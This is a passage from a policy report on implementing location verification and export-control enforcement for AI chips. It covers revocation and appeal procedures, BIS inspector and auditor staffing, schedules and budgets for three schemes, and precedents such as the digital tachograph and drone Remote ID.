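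A chip authority would have fewer customers and could know them better, but replacing a certificate could be harder if it required new firmware or a site visit. The authority should decide in advance who qualifies for extra time, and keep a phone number for every owner. One commenter on Rowley's report argued that DigiCert should have revoked first and told customers afterwards. Revoking first might work for a location certificate, since the chip keeps running, but with an operating licence it would stop the machines of people who had done nothing wrong.

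### Denial orders and appeals

BIS can already cut off a company quickly with a temporary denial order. The order bars a person or firm from taking part in exports covered by US controls, and bars others from supplying them or servicing their controlled goods. BIS can obtain one without warning the target, but it must show that the order is necessary in the public interest to prevent an imminent violation. "Imminent" can mean either likely or soon. BIS may point, for example, to past violations that were deliberate or covert.

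An order lasts up to 180 days, and BIS can seek renewals. BIS issued one against the Iranian airline Mahan Air in 2008 and was still renewing it more than 15 years later. The target can appeal at any time to an administrative law judge, who has ten working days to make a recommendation. The Under Secretary who heads BIS then has five working days to make the department's final decision. An appeal should therefore take about three weeks, but the official who decides it runs the agency that sought the order.

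Denial orders suit a reporting scheme because they leave the chip running. But their ban on servicing covers installation and modification, so Nvidia would probably have to stop supplying updates, including those for the location software. BIS should exempt that software, or the agency will lose track of the chips it most wants to watch.

The same procedure would be much harsher if applied to operating licences. An owner wrongly denied the use of 1,000 chips during a three-week appeal would lose about $1 million at the rental price above. A licensing body should normally give notice, show the owner the location readings and the inspector's findings, and keep renewing the licence until a separate body has heard the appeal. It could skip the notice if it had specific evidence that the owner was about to move the chips, but should then hold a hearing within days.

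Wrongful decisions also need a quick remedy. Web certificate authorities are not allowed to suspend a certificate, so they have to issue a new one after a mistaken revocation. A chip registry should allow a temporary mark that lapses unless BIS confirms it, and staff should be able to lift the mark the same day.

It is less clear who would pay for a mistake. The US government is generally immune from claims over officials' discretionary decisions, so owners would probably get nothing unless Congress provided for compensation. A private operator could limit its liability by contract, but that wouldn't keep disputes out of court. DigiCert's standard agreement allowed it to revoke certificates without notice when industry rules required it, and Alegeus still got its restraining order. The export-control exemption in the June text might protect BIS from a similar order in the United States, but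 it wouldn't protect the operator of a landmark or data centre from an order by a Malaysian court.

### Rehearsals, staff and time

Web authorities must now have a plan for mass revocation and test it every year. The plan covers the threshold for activating it, customers' contact details, each person's role, the steps that software can do, and target times. The tests may not revoke certificates that customers are using. A chip authority should likewise practise on its own test machines, and before launch it should rehearse at least these cases:

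- A thief copies a factory's signing key, and staff have to list every certificate under it and enrol the honest chips again.
- BIS marks the wrong chip on a Friday evening, and the owner asks for a correction.
- A court forbids the authority to revoke one customer's certificates while it is revoking thousands of others.
- The status server fails while landmark operators are checking replies.
- A firmware update turns out to be faulty after some owners have installed it.
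- Staff try to reach every owner within 24 hours, and count how many answer.

The web rules also require someone to be available at all hours. Outsiders as well as customers can report a problem, and the authority has 24 hours to investigate and send preliminary findings to the customer and whoever reported the problem. Covering one post around the clock takes five or six people, as on the licensing body's duty desk. Putting two people on every shift, so that nobody can revoke a certificate alone, would take 11 staff and about $2.6 million a year at CBO's average cost. Having one person on shift and a colleague on call would take about six staff and $1.4 million a year. A scheme that already has a licensing body could give this work to its duty desk. A reporting scheme could start more cheaply with staff on call, because its revocations don't stop chips from working and a delay of a few hours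 would do little harm.

Writing the procedure might take two to four months. There is a comparable figure from the web: the CA/Browser Forum (2025) posted its mass revocation requirement on 22 July 2025 and applied it from 1 December, which gave authorities 132 days. They already had staff and customers, so a new body could need longer. Recruitment and vetting take three to nine months, as for the certificate authority, and can overlap with the writing. Rehearsals and corrections might add two or three months. That gives

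3 + 2 = 5 months in the fast case,

9 + 3 = 12 months in the slow case.

These assumptions leave out the time needed to create an appeals body. If BIS used its existing administrative law judges, they would mainly need training in reading location evidence. A new tribunal would need its own legal basis and members. A scheme with operating licences should not refuse any renewals until that tribunal can hear cases.

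## Recruiting and paying for inspectors and auditors

A failed location check doesn't prove that anyone has diverted a chip, so somebody has to investigate. In an illustrative scheme with a million chips at 500 sites, that would take about 50 inspectors and 5 to 25 analysts. BIS has about 25 officials abroad, and they check exports of every kind. Recruiting and posting many more would probably take one to two and a half years, so private auditors are likely to make most of the early visits. The companies they inspect would normally pay them, and auditors paid this way have a poor record unless a regulator controls who hires them.

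### What only people can check

For chips that can't sign a reply, such as Nvidia's A100, an inspector has to read the serial number and compare it with the registry. The inspector should read the number from the chip's own board, because anyone can move a labelled case to another machine. Opening a working server interrupts the owner's business, so the inspector and the owner need to agree beforehand on how many machines the staff will switch off.

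Inspectors also need to visit isolated data centres and warehouses, where landmark servers can't reach the chips. In a warehouse, they can count the sealed boxes and open a few at random, ideally soon after delivery.

When a connected chip gives a suspicious reading, an analyst starts with a phone call and a request for records. Those records also need checking, because end-use certificates and letters of assurance are essentially a company's claims about itself (NYU, *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub*, 2024). An inspector should therefore get the list of serial numbers from the chip maker before asking the owner for one.

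The scheme also needs auditors to check its operators. These auditors visit landmark servers to confirm their addresses, compare the certificate authority's records with factory output, reread a sample of licensing decisions and repeat some of the private auditors' visits. None of them should work for the operator they are checking.

Inspectors rarely have time to examine every server, but a random sample can reveal a large fraud, such as a diverted shipment. If 25 of the 250 servers in a hall are replicas, a random sample of 27 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If only two are replicas, inspectors have to sample 194 servers for the same chance, so sampling is a poor way to detect the theft of a few machines.

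### Two illustrative caseloads

Suppose that 1% of a million chips give a suspicious reading each month and that each reading takes an analyst two hours:

1,000,000 × 0.01 × 2 = 20,000 hours a month.

That would take 125 full-time staff if each worked 160 hours a month, and they would cost $30 million a year at CBO's average cost per BIS employee. It would take 150 staff at the 1,600 hours a year assumed for licensing staff, which allows for leave and training.

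Most of that work would be repetition, since a single fault in a building can produce hundreds of suspicious readings. If analysts group the readings into cases,

staff = *F* × *h* / (*g* × 160),

where *F* is the number of flagged chips a month, *g* the average number of chips in a case and *h* the hours per case.

| How analysts group 10,000 flagged chips | Cases a month | Hours per case | Staff |
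|---|---|---|---|
| One case per chip | 10,000 | 2 | 125 |
| One case per eight-chip server | 1,250 | 2 | 16 |
| One case per site, with flags at all 500 sites | 500 | 8 | 25 |
| One case per incident, with 100 chips in each | 100 | 8 | 5 |

The second row assumes that all eight chips in a server fail together. The third pessimistically assumes about 20 scattered failures a month at every site, which take analysts longer to sort out.

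Grouping silent chips into one case can hide smuggling. If someone removed 16 chips while a network failure had cut off the whole building, an analyst who closed the case when the network recovered would not notice they were gone. The software should test every chip again after the repair and open a new case for any that still don't respond.

For visits, suppose that two inspectors go to each of 500 sites twice a year and spend five days on each visit, including travel and the report:

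500 × 2 × 2 × 5 = 10,000 working days a year.

If each inspector works 200 days a year, the scheme needs 50 inspectors. Some visits would fail and need repeating. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, 94 of BIS's 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus (14%) ended as "unverified", meaning that the officer could not complete them. BIS had chosen those targets because they looked risky, so routine visits to data centres should fail less often.

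### What BIS has now

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. All but 54 took place after the goods had shipped. Officers posted abroad did about 88% of the checks, and there were 12 of them in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). That is about 135 checks per officer for the year, or two to three a week.

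At that pace, eight officers could make the 1,000 visits in the example. But a typical BIS check must be far shorter than a five-day audit by two people. It may be long enough to confirm that one shipment arrived, but checking a hall with 2,000 chips takes longer.

BIS is growing. David Peters (2026), who runs its enforcement unit, gave the unit's 2025 funding in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* and told Congress that its resources were "spread thin". Jeffrey Kessler (2026), who heads BIS, gave the figures for the next two years in *FY27 BIS Budget*.

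| Enforcement unit | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | $87 million | $122 million | $301 million |
| Positions | – | 299 | 669 |
| Officers or officials abroad | 12 | 25 | 65 |

The administration requested $450 million for BIS as a whole for 2027, compared with the $235 million that Congress granted for 2026, according to the trade lawyer Olga Torres (2026). She puts the enforcement share of the request at about $255 million, well below Kessler's figure. Congress doesn't always grant the full request. For 2026, BIS received 78% of the $303 million requested in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025).

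BIS's funding for fiscal year 2027 was still uncertain on 12 November, six weeks into the year. *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, a summary of the Senate Appropriations Committee's bill by the committee's Republicans, lists $414.2 million for BIS. But the text of the bill, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026), was still a draft. Without a final bill, agencies usually run on temporary funding at about the previous year's level, which makes it hard to hire for new work.

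Few of the new staff would inspect anything abroad. The request covers 290 more enforcement agents in the United States and 40 more officers overseas, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*. Domestic agents investigate crimes, and BIS reported in its 2026 submission that they already had an average of 26 cases and another 19 leads each.

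The request also shows what an inspector might really cost. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* gives $151.9 million for the new agents and overseas officers together:

$151.9 million / 330 ≈ $460,000 each.

That is nearly twice the average cost CBO used for the ten staff who would handle rules and paperwork. Equipment, travel and foreign housing could account for much of the difference. At the higher rate, 50 government inspectors would cost $23 million a year, compared with $12 million at CBO's average.

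The 2027 request would add 370 positions to BIS's enforcement unit in a single year, faster than BIS has ever expanded it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that BIS as a whole grew from 403 funded positions in fiscal 2013 to 585 in 2024. Enforcement accounted for 76 of the added positions, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025). GAO also found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan.

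### Checks that nobody finished

More inspectors would not help much if nobody acted on their reports. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), published in June, reviewed checks in China and Hong Kong. BIS had approved 642 checks on shipped goods there over five fiscal years, about one for every 14,600 exports. Ninety-nine of the checks were still open in its case system, and 23 of those 99 had never taken place. Those 23 involved goods worth $1.75 million.

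Officers had carried out most of the other 76, but the specialists in charge had not rated the results and sent them to a supervisor. BIS's guidance gives specialists ten days to do this when a result is good and five when it is bad. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases the specialists had failed to put companies with bad results on a watch list that BIS uses to screen licence applications. Managers learned of the backlog from the auditors, partly because the case system can't send reminders.

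BIS accepted both of the inspector general's recommendations, which were to monitor each end-use check until it closes and to report the results to the head of enforcement. But it disputed the overall finding that its enforcement in China was inadequate, arguing that these checks are only one part of its enforcement there.

An earlier review, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), found similar problems in the checks related to Russia and Belarus. The auditors examined 157 checks in detail, and for 111 of them the case system lacked supporting records such as shipping documents or photographs. For seven, specialists couldn't find any documents, not even the officer's trip report. One company was added to the watch list 706 days after its check closed.

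In its defence, BIS pointed out that almost 20% of these checks had ended as unfavourable or unverified, which suggests that officers were visiting the right places. It also objected to comparing the number of checks with total exports, since many exports are harmless or outside its authority.

The inspector general wanted BIS to work out a suitable number of checks for high-risk shipments, but BIS refused, arguing that an arbitrary target would make officers rush. That is a reasonable objection to a quota, but a chip scheme can calculate how many visits are needed to achieve a given chance of detection. It can also avoid the backlog cheaply, with software that gives every case a named owner and deadline and alerts a supervisor when the deadline passes.

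### Hiring an officer and getting permission to visit

Posting an officer abroad takes more steps than hiring an analyst in Washington. The officer needs a security clearance, training in both export law and chip hardware, and sometimes a new language. The basic federal course for criminal investigators alone takes about three months. Before the officer moves, the US ambassador has to approve the extra post, and the host country has to accept the officer.

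| Step | BIS officer abroad | Private auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | 3–6 months | 1–3 months |
| Clearance or vetting | 3–9 months | 1–2 months |
| Training | 3–6 months | 1–2 months |
| Posting or visas | 2–9 months | 0–1 month |
| Total if nothing overlaps | 11–30 months | 3–8 months |

All these allowances are assumptions, but we can roughly check them against BIS's own growth. BIS went from 12 officers abroad in June 2025 to 25 officials in July 2026, an average of one more a month, though the two counts may not cover the same jobs and the second may include vacancies. At that pace, adding 40 more would take over three years.

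BIS can start sooner by sending people it already employs. Under its Sentinel programme, agents based in the United States travel to countries that have no resident officer. A few travelling teams could do the first chip inspections, though their criminal cases at home would have to wait.

American officials need permission to enter a data centre in another country. According to the review of the Russia and Belarus checks, BIS staff notify foreign governments, companies or both before a check, and coordinate the visit with US embassies. An export licence can require the buyer to admit inspectors, but it can't bind the buyer's government.

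BIS has put pressure on governments that refuse to allow checks. In October 2022 it announced that if a government prevented a check for 60 days, BIS would start to restrict exports to the company concerned, and would tighten the restrictions after another 60. The number of checks in China and Hong Kong then rose from 62 in fiscal 2022 to 238 in 2023, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General. China also lifted its pandemic restrictions that winter, which may explain part of the increase.

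Officials setting up a chip scheme should negotiate standing consent for inspections with the main host countries instead of asking for each visit. The agreement should settle how much notice inspectors give, whether a local official accompanies them and whether they may take data away. Negotiations are assumed to take one to six months per country, and they can run while BIS recruits. Private auditors need less from the host government because the owner lets them in under a contract, but they still need visas and must obey local secrecy laws.

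### The proposal for private auditors

Onni Aarne and Erich Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* proposes that BIS require importers of certain goods to hire a private auditor, which would report evidence of violations to BIS. BIS would accredit the audit firms, approve their audit plans and penalise any that failed to carry them out. The auditors could include large accounting firms, testing and inspection companies such as SGS, and new specialist firms.

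BIS could require audits through the licence conditions it can already set, or it could exempt a sale from licensing if the buyer hired an approved auditor. The exemption would give buyers a reason to want the audits.

Under the proposal, auditors would normally make random visits, count the servers and examine a few closely. Aarne and Grunewald estimate that about 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting within six months that a randomly chosen chip had been diverted, if larger sites get more visits.

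That rate depends heavily on how many sites hold the chips. If *S* sites hold equal numbers and auditors choose among them at random, the chance of missing a particular site in *v* visits is

(1 − 1/*S*)^*v*.

At 70 visits a month, auditors would make 420 visits in six months. With about 140 sites, that gives a 95% chance of reaching any given site. With 500 equal sites the chance falls to 57%, and a 95% chance would take about 250 visits a month. Chips are concentrated in large data centres, which is a reason to use the lower visit rate, but a smuggler may prefer a small site. Auditors could instead visit all 500 sites in rotation, which would take about seven months at 70 a month, but an owner who had just been visited would know that the next visit was months away.

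The estimated cost is $2.5 million a year per million chips, or about $3,000 a visit. That is realistic for short visits, since a BIS officer who costs $460,000 a year and makes 135 checks in that time costs about $3,400 a check. The five-day visits by two people would cost about $12,000 each at CBO's average, or $12 million a year for 1,000 visits. That is still only $12 a chip, and the proposal values each chip at about $50,000. Aarne and Grunewald's claim that audits would be cheap for the buyer therefore holds even for much longer visits. However, CSET found that pinging detects at least as many diverted chips per dollar as audits do.

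### How long accreditation would take

Aarne and Grunewald estimate, "with high uncertainty", that three BIS staff could start the programme in two to five months and that 6 to 14 could run it. They reason that BIS already did similar work for its Validated End User programme, including vetting companies and coordinating visits.

But starting the programme is only the first step. Firms then have to apply, BIS has to approve their audit plans, and the auditors have to train on real chips. If approval takes two to six months and training and trial visits another two to four, the lead time is

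2 + 2 + 2 = 6 months in the fast case,

5 + 6 + 4 = 15 months in the slow case.

These additions are assumptions, but two real programmes support the slow case. BIS approved the first companies for its Validated End User programme 15 months after proposing it. Congress created a board to oversee the auditors of public companies in July 2002, after the Enron accounting scandal, and American audit firms had to register with it by October 2003, about 15 months later.

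BIS could save time by accepting firms that already meet ISO/IEC 17020, an international standard for inspection bodies that covers competence and independence. It would then only have to test auditors on skills specific to chips, such as recognising a replica server and checking a signed reply.

### When the audited company pays

Under the proposal, importers would choose and pay their own auditors, so they could favour lenient ones. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat similarly had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran a field experiment there with the state regulator, changing the rules for about half of 473 factories. The regulator assigned auditors to these factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and other engineers repeated some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for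 accurate reports. Auditors had routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really above it. The new rules made them 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

The researchers changed several rules at once, so the result doesn't show which one mattered most. Counting servers also differs from measuring smoke, and a large accounting firm has more reputation to lose than a small local laboratory. The experiment is still a strong reason to let BIS assign the auditors and collect a standard fee from importers.

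TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing company, had a reputation to protect but still missed a fraud at PIP, a French maker of breast implants whose quality system it certified. PIP was filling implants with cheap industrial silicone, and its staff knew when TÜV's inspections were coming and hid the evidence beforehand. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it too, and French courts disagreed for years about whether TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

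Chip auditors could run into the same problem if host governments insist on notice. A day's notice would probably do little harm, because nobody can bring thousands of chips back from China overnight, but a month's notice would give a smuggler time to borrow servers or build replicas. Either way, the auditors should choose which servers to examine only after they arrive.

The penalty in the proposal also needs to be broader. BIS could punish a firm that failed to carry out its plan, but a lenient auditor could follow every step of the plan and ignore what it saw. Repeat inspections would expose this. Repeating 10% of 840 visits a year, with two people spending five days on each, would require about four extra inspectors. They should choose which visits to repeat without telling the auditors, and repeat them within days, before an honest owner has had reason to move anything.

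### Video inspections and Nvidia's own checks

Remote video can let a small team do many more inspections. In an auditor-directed walkthrough, the auditor tells someone at the site where to point the camera. Suppose this takes two auditors half a day. If 800 of the 1,000 yearly visits became video inspections, the work would need about 14 people instead of 50, with four doing the video inspections and ten doing the remaining visits.

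But the owner controls what a camera shows, and Avellar warns that a smuggler could use AI to fake the feed. An auditor can make staging harder by choosing a rack at random and asking staff to unplug a particular server while the landmark operator checks that its chips stop responding. Even then, an accomplice in another building could unplug the real server at the same moment.

Video is therefore most useful for clearing up a minor doubt about an owner with a good record, such as a connection that has slowed. It should not be the final check when chips have gone missing. Isolated sites would need in-person visits from the start, because they have no landmark readings to support the video.

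Nvidia has promised a third kind of inspection. It will check customers' sites after delivery to make sure chips remain where they are allowed to be, CBS News reported. Nvidia has some advantages over BIS, because it employs engineers who understand the hardware and can visit under a sales contract without waiting for two governments to agree. These checks could begin well before a new BIS officer reaches a post.

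The announcement, as CBS News reported it, did not specify how many sites Nvidia will visit, how often, or whether BIS will see the results. The value of Nvidia's site visits as evidence depends on these details. For example, a single check a week after the scheduled delivery date would catch a shipment that never arrived, but not one that was moved elsewhere a month later.

Nvidia would also be inspecting its own customers, and a supplier's staff can be involved in violations themselves. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), one of the three people charged in the $2.5 billion server case was a co-founder and board member of Super Micro, which made the servers. If the charges are true, a check by Super Micro could have been run by the people it was meant to catch. BIS should therefore treat Nvidia's visits as a first check that doesn't replace independent ones.

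## A worked schedule and budget, checked against comparable programmes

Different teams can recruit inspectors, create keys and install landmark servers at the same time, but some tasks have to wait for others. The full schedule is therefore much shorter than the sum of the lead times, but longer than the longest one. On middle assumptions, officials could begin acting 15 months after a law is signed, using locations reported by a chip maker. Accredited private firms could do the checking after 22 months, and a government body could enforce operating licences after 34. Three earlier programmes, which gave lorry recorders, drones and medicines a verifiable identity, took 15% to 87% longer to start than planned. Allowing for similar delays, safer estimates are about 18, 26 and 64 months.

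### How to find the critical path

The method has two passes. The planner first lists the tasks and, for each one, the tasks it has to wait for. Working forwards from month 0,

start = the latest finish among the tasks it waits for,

finish = start + duration.

The planner then works backwards from the end date to find the latest date each task could start without delaying the whole scheme. A task's slack is the gap between its earliest and latest start dates. The tasks with no slack form the critical path, and speeding up any other task doesn't bring the end date forward.

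Month 0 is the day the president signs a law. *First use* is the day when a check on some chips has legal force and somebody is on duty to act on the result. For operating licences, that means a chip would stop if its licence ran out. *Full coverage* is when the scheme has reached every chip that can take part.

In the table below, "borrowed" means taken from a comparable system. Most durations come from the earlier component estimates, and each middle value is a round number between the two ends of its range.

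| Task | Low, middle and high duration (months) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed rule | 4, 9, 14 | Middle is the legal limit in the June 2026 text; others assumed |
| Final rule, from signing | 6, 12, 18 | Low assumed; middle is the legal limit; high borrowed from the AI Diffusion Rule |
| New public money | 3, 9, 12 | Middle is the wait from January to the next budget year; others assumed |
| Government analysts | 3, 6, 9 | Assumed |
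| Landmark network | 6, 10, 15 | Assumed |
| Accreditation and training of auditors | 6, 10, 15 | Assumed; high matches the Validated End User programme |
| Revocation procedure | 5, 8, 12 | Assumed |
| Certificate authority with its own root key | 9, 14, 19 | Assumed; Let's Encrypt and ICANN took 17 and 13 months |
| Chips that check licences | 6, 12, 36 | Assumed, from Petrie's estimates and, for new silicon, Transformer's |
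| Government inspectors abroad | 11, 20, 30 | Assumed |
| Appeals tribunal | 6, 12, 18 | Assumed |
| Enrolling and reviewing owners | 3, 6, 9 | Assumed |
| Trial in which no chip stops | 3, 5, 6 | Assumed |

None of these durations is a direct measurement of chip governance. The closest thing to one is the rate at which owners have joined Nvidia's tracking tool, which helps to estimate full coverage. Fleet Intelligence had reached more than 100,000 GPUs 203 days after its release, or about 15,000 a month. If all of those GPUs counted towards a million exported chips, the rest would take

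900,000 / 15,000 = 60 months.

A scheme that relied on volunteers would therefore need another five years. A legal requirement should work faster, but nobody knows by how much. The maker's schedule assumes enrolment ten times as fast in the low case (6 months), five times as fast in the middle case (12 months) and two and a half times as fast in the high case (24 months).

### One schedule step by step

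The government licensing scheme has the most tasks, so it shows the method best. This is its middle case:

| Task | Waits for | Starts | Ends | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New public money | – | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Final rule | – | 0 | 12 | 11 |
| Chips that check licences | – | 0 | 12 | 11 |
| Certificate authority | Money | 9 | 23 | 0 |
| Revocation procedure | Money | 9 | 17 | 17 |
| Appeals tribunal | Money | 9 | 21 | 13 |
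| Government inspectors | Money | 9 | 29 | 5 |
| Enrolling and reviewing owners | Rule, chips, certificate authority | 23 | 29 | 0 |
| Trial | Enrolment | 29 | 34 | 0 |

Enrolment can't begin until month 23, when the certificate authority opens, even though the rule and the firmware have been ready for almost a year. The critical path runs from the budget through the certificate authority, enrolment and the trial:

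9 + 14 + 6 + 5 = 34 months.

The schedule doesn't list the licensing body's own rules as a separate task, because its staff can write them while Commerce writes the final rule. Adding time for them would overstate the schedule by several months.

In the high case, the critical path changes. If existing chips can't enforce a licence securely, the makers need to produce new ones, which arrive in month 36, five months after the certificate authority is ready. Enrolment and the trial bring the total to 51 months.

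### The three schemes

In the maker's scheme, the company uses its existing keys and rents its landmark servers. It can start on the day of signing, since it already runs a tracking service and needs no public money. BIS still has to publish the rule and hire analysts who can read the results.

In the private scheme, accredited firms run the landmarks and visit the sites. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the implementation outline, suggests that network security companies could help run the landmarks, since they already monitor networks for threats. These companies would probably wait for the proposed rule before spending much, and BIS would accredit auditors once the rule was final.

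The government scheme issues operating licences without a location condition. Adding landmark servers would cost more but wouldn't delay the scheme, because they would be ready before the certificate authority or the new chips.

| Result in months (low, middle, high) | Maker reports locations | Accredited firms verify and inspect | Government issues operating licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use | 6, 15, 21 | 12, 22, 33 | 18, 34, 51 |
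| Full coverage | 12, 27, 45 | 19, 34, 57 | 30, 58, 84 |
| What sets the middle date for first use | Money for analysts, then hiring them | Final rule, then accreditation | Money, then the certificate authority |

Full coverage for the private firms means at least one visit to each of 500 sites. That takes seven months at the rate in Aarne and Grunewald's proposal, while the middle case allows 12 months and the high case 24. For operating licences, the low case assumes that owners of existing chips install new firmware over 12 months, and the middle case assumes 24. The high case assumes that new chips replace the old ones over four years, starting from month 36. The four-year figure comes from an expert estimate that Ansari cites.

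Avellar's one-year estimate falls between the low and middle cases for the maker's scheme, so it is fair if BIS finds its analysts quickly.

The low cases are less likely than they look. The low case for the maker's scheme requires the final rule, the landmark network and the analysts all to be ready in month 6. If each had an independent one-in-ten chance of being that quick, the scheme would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting on time. A determined administration might speed up all three together, so the real chance is higher, but still much lower than one in ten. The middle cases are optimistic for the same reason. Two independent tasks that each have an even chance of being ready by month 12 have only a one-in-four chance of both being ready by then.

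### What could start before a law passes

Early work only helps if it shortens the critical path. For the maker's scheme, the most useful early step is for BIS to train analysts it already employs, which would bring first use forward from month 15 to month 12. First use would then have to wait for the final rule. To start sooner, BIS would have to require location checks as a condition of individual export licences, as it already can for several countries. The slowest task would then be the landmark network, which would take ten months from whenever the maker began.

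Under the private scheme, BIS could draft provisional terms for auditors now and publish them with its proposed rule. Accreditation would then finish in month 19 instead of month 22. Saving more time would also require landmark operators to start earlier, because their network would not be ready until month 19. They could begin with the one-month trial of rented servers, which needs no legal authority.

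For operating licences, NIST could use existing funds to write the certificate policy, vet staff and buy security modules. If it started work on the certificate authority at signing instead of nine months later, enrolment could begin in month 14 and the trial could end in month 25. But the inspectors would not be ready until month 29, so starting nine months earlier would save only five months. BIS could save the other four months by using accredited auditors until its own officers arrived.

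Refusing licences and hiring dozens of permanent staff can't start early, because the first needs a law and the second an appropriation.

### Staff and costs

The staff numbers again come mostly from the estimates for each component. The figure of ten BIS staff comes from CBO, and the range for accreditation comes partly from Aarne and Grunewald. The other figures are assumptions.

| Staff (low, middle, high) | Maker reports locations | Accredited firms verify and inspect | Government issues operating licences |
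|---|---|---|---|
| BIS rules and paperwork | 10, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 10 |
| Landmark network | 6, 12, 18 | 6, 12, 18 | – |
| Analysts | 5, 16, 25 | 5, 16, 25 | – |
| Revocation outside office hours | 0, 6, 11 | 0, 6, 11 | In the licensing body |
| Inspectors or auditors | 2, 5, 10 | 10, 25, 50 | 10, 25, 50 |
| Accreditation and repeat visits | – | 7, 13, 19 | – |
| Certificate authority | – | – | 10, 10, 10 |
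| Licensing body | – | – | 30, 72, 160 |
| Appeals tribunal | – | – | 3, 5, 10 |
| Total | 23, 49, 74 | 38, 82, 133 | 63, 122, 240 |

In the maker's scheme, inspectors visit only 40, 100 or 200 suspicious sites a year, depending on the case. In the middle case for the private firms, they visit every site once a year for five days. In the middle case for the licensing body, it has 1,000 owners to review.

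Both pay rates are borrowed. Government inspectors cost $460,000 a year, the average in BIS's 2027 request, and everybody else costs $240,000, CBO's average. Server rental adds $0.1 million, $0.6 million or $1.4 million a year where there are landmarks. Start-up cost is

one-off purchases + a share of one year's running cost,

because most staff have to join before the service opens. The share is a quarter in the low case, half in the middle case and a whole year in the high case. One-off purchases are $0.5–2 million for landmark software. For the government scheme they are $1–3 million for the certificate authority and $1–6 million for the registry and licensing software. These are all assumptions.

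| Cost in millions of dollars (low, middle, high) | Maker reports locations | Accredited firms verify and inspect | Government issues operating licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 2, 8, 23 | 3, 11, 36 | 6, 22, 78 |
| Each year | 6, 13, 21 | 9, 21, 34 | 17, 35, 69 |
| Each year per chip, middle case | $13 | $21 | $35 |

Adding a location condition to the operating licences would cost another $3 million to $12 million a year. The budgets leave out the makers' engineering, any redesign of the chips and the time of the owners' staff. Together, these could cost more than everything in the table.

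Even so, the totals are far above the published figures. CBO's estimate includes ten employees, a fifth of the staff in the maker's middle case and a twelfth of the staff in the government's. Starting the maker's scheme and running it for three years would cost about $48 million in the middle case, compared with the estimate of under $1 million in the IAPS report *Location Verification for AI Chips*. Staff costs account for most of the difference. An official estimate may follow, because the House Rules Committee's June text would require Commerce to immediately start an assessment that includes an analysis of potential costs.

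### The digital tachograph

A tachograph records how long a lorry or coach driver has been driving. The EU decided in 1998 to replace paper-based tachographs, which were easy to falsify, with digital ones. The digital system resembles a chip scheme more closely than any other programme does, because it has a root authority, national card issuers, certified devices and roadside inspectors.

*Digital Tachograph System European Root Policy* (Bishop and Nordvik, 2009) sets out three levels of keys. A European root authority in Italy certifies one authority in each country. The national authorities certify the keys in recorders and in the cards that drivers, companies, workshops and inspectors use. The root authority won't serve a country until it has approved that country's policy, and continued service depends on audits. It guarantees to answer each request within a month and has to look after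 its root key for 30 years. A chip authority that shared control with allied governments would need similar arrangements.

The European Commission published the recorders' technical specification on 5 August 2002, which was supposed to make them compulsory in new vehicles 24 months later. They became compulsory on 1 May 2006, almost 21 months late (European Ombudsman, 2008).

The recorder makers caused the first delay. They needed security, functional and interoperability certificates before regulators could approve their devices, and approval was due by August 2003. In January 2003 the Commission heard that they would miss that date, but it kept the August 2004 deadline, partly because one maker promised approval by the end of the year. By September it was clear that the first approval would come in April 2004 at best. Vehicle makers then needed 12 to 18 months to test the device and prepare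 their production lines, so they would be ready between April and October 2005 at the earliest, too late for the deadline.

National authorities had their own work to finish, including laws, card-issuing systems, workshop approvals and inspector training. *EU gives 16 month reprieve on tachos* (2004), a report in the trade magazine Commercial Motor, gave an estimate of at least four months for testing the different countries' cards. In spring 2005, nine months after the original deadline, some countries still had no certificate from the root authority.

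Politics accounts for much of the remaining delay. The Commission believed that the industry was ready for August 2005, but the European Parliament and national governments were still negotiating a new law that contained the start date. The legal process was probably not the only cause, because the Commission gave this account while defending itself against a complaint, and some governments asked for more time to prepare.

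The start date applied only to new vehicles, so coverage took much longer. Six months after that date, only 141,000 of almost 1.4 million British drivers (10%) had a card, according to *Ticking tacho timebomb* (Gray, 2006).

The British Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Passenger and Goods Vehicles (Recording Equipment)* (2005) forecast that setting up and running the system would cost £72 million over five years, for an estimated 1.4 million drivers and 120,000 companies. That is £14.4 million a year, or roughly $26 million at 2005 exchange rates, not adjusted for inflation. The chip licensing body and its supporting offices would cost $17 million to $69 million a year, so the British figure suggests that this range is about right. Issuing a card every five years is simpler than reviewing a chip owner every year, but there were many more drivers than there would be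 chip owners.

Users paid for the system through a £38 fee for each new card. The department expected to issue about 1.4 million driver cards and 400,000 company cards over the five years, which would raise £68.4 million before renewals and replacements. A chip authority could fund itself the same way.

### Remote ID for drones

Remote ID works like a number plate for drones. A drone broadcasts its identity and position by radio, and the police can look up its owner. Congress asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to develop standards for this in July 2016. The FAA published its final rule, *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft*, four and a half years later, in January 2021. The rule gave manufacturers until 16 September 2022 to build compliant drones, and operators until 16 September 2023 to start flying only with Remote ID or in approved areas.

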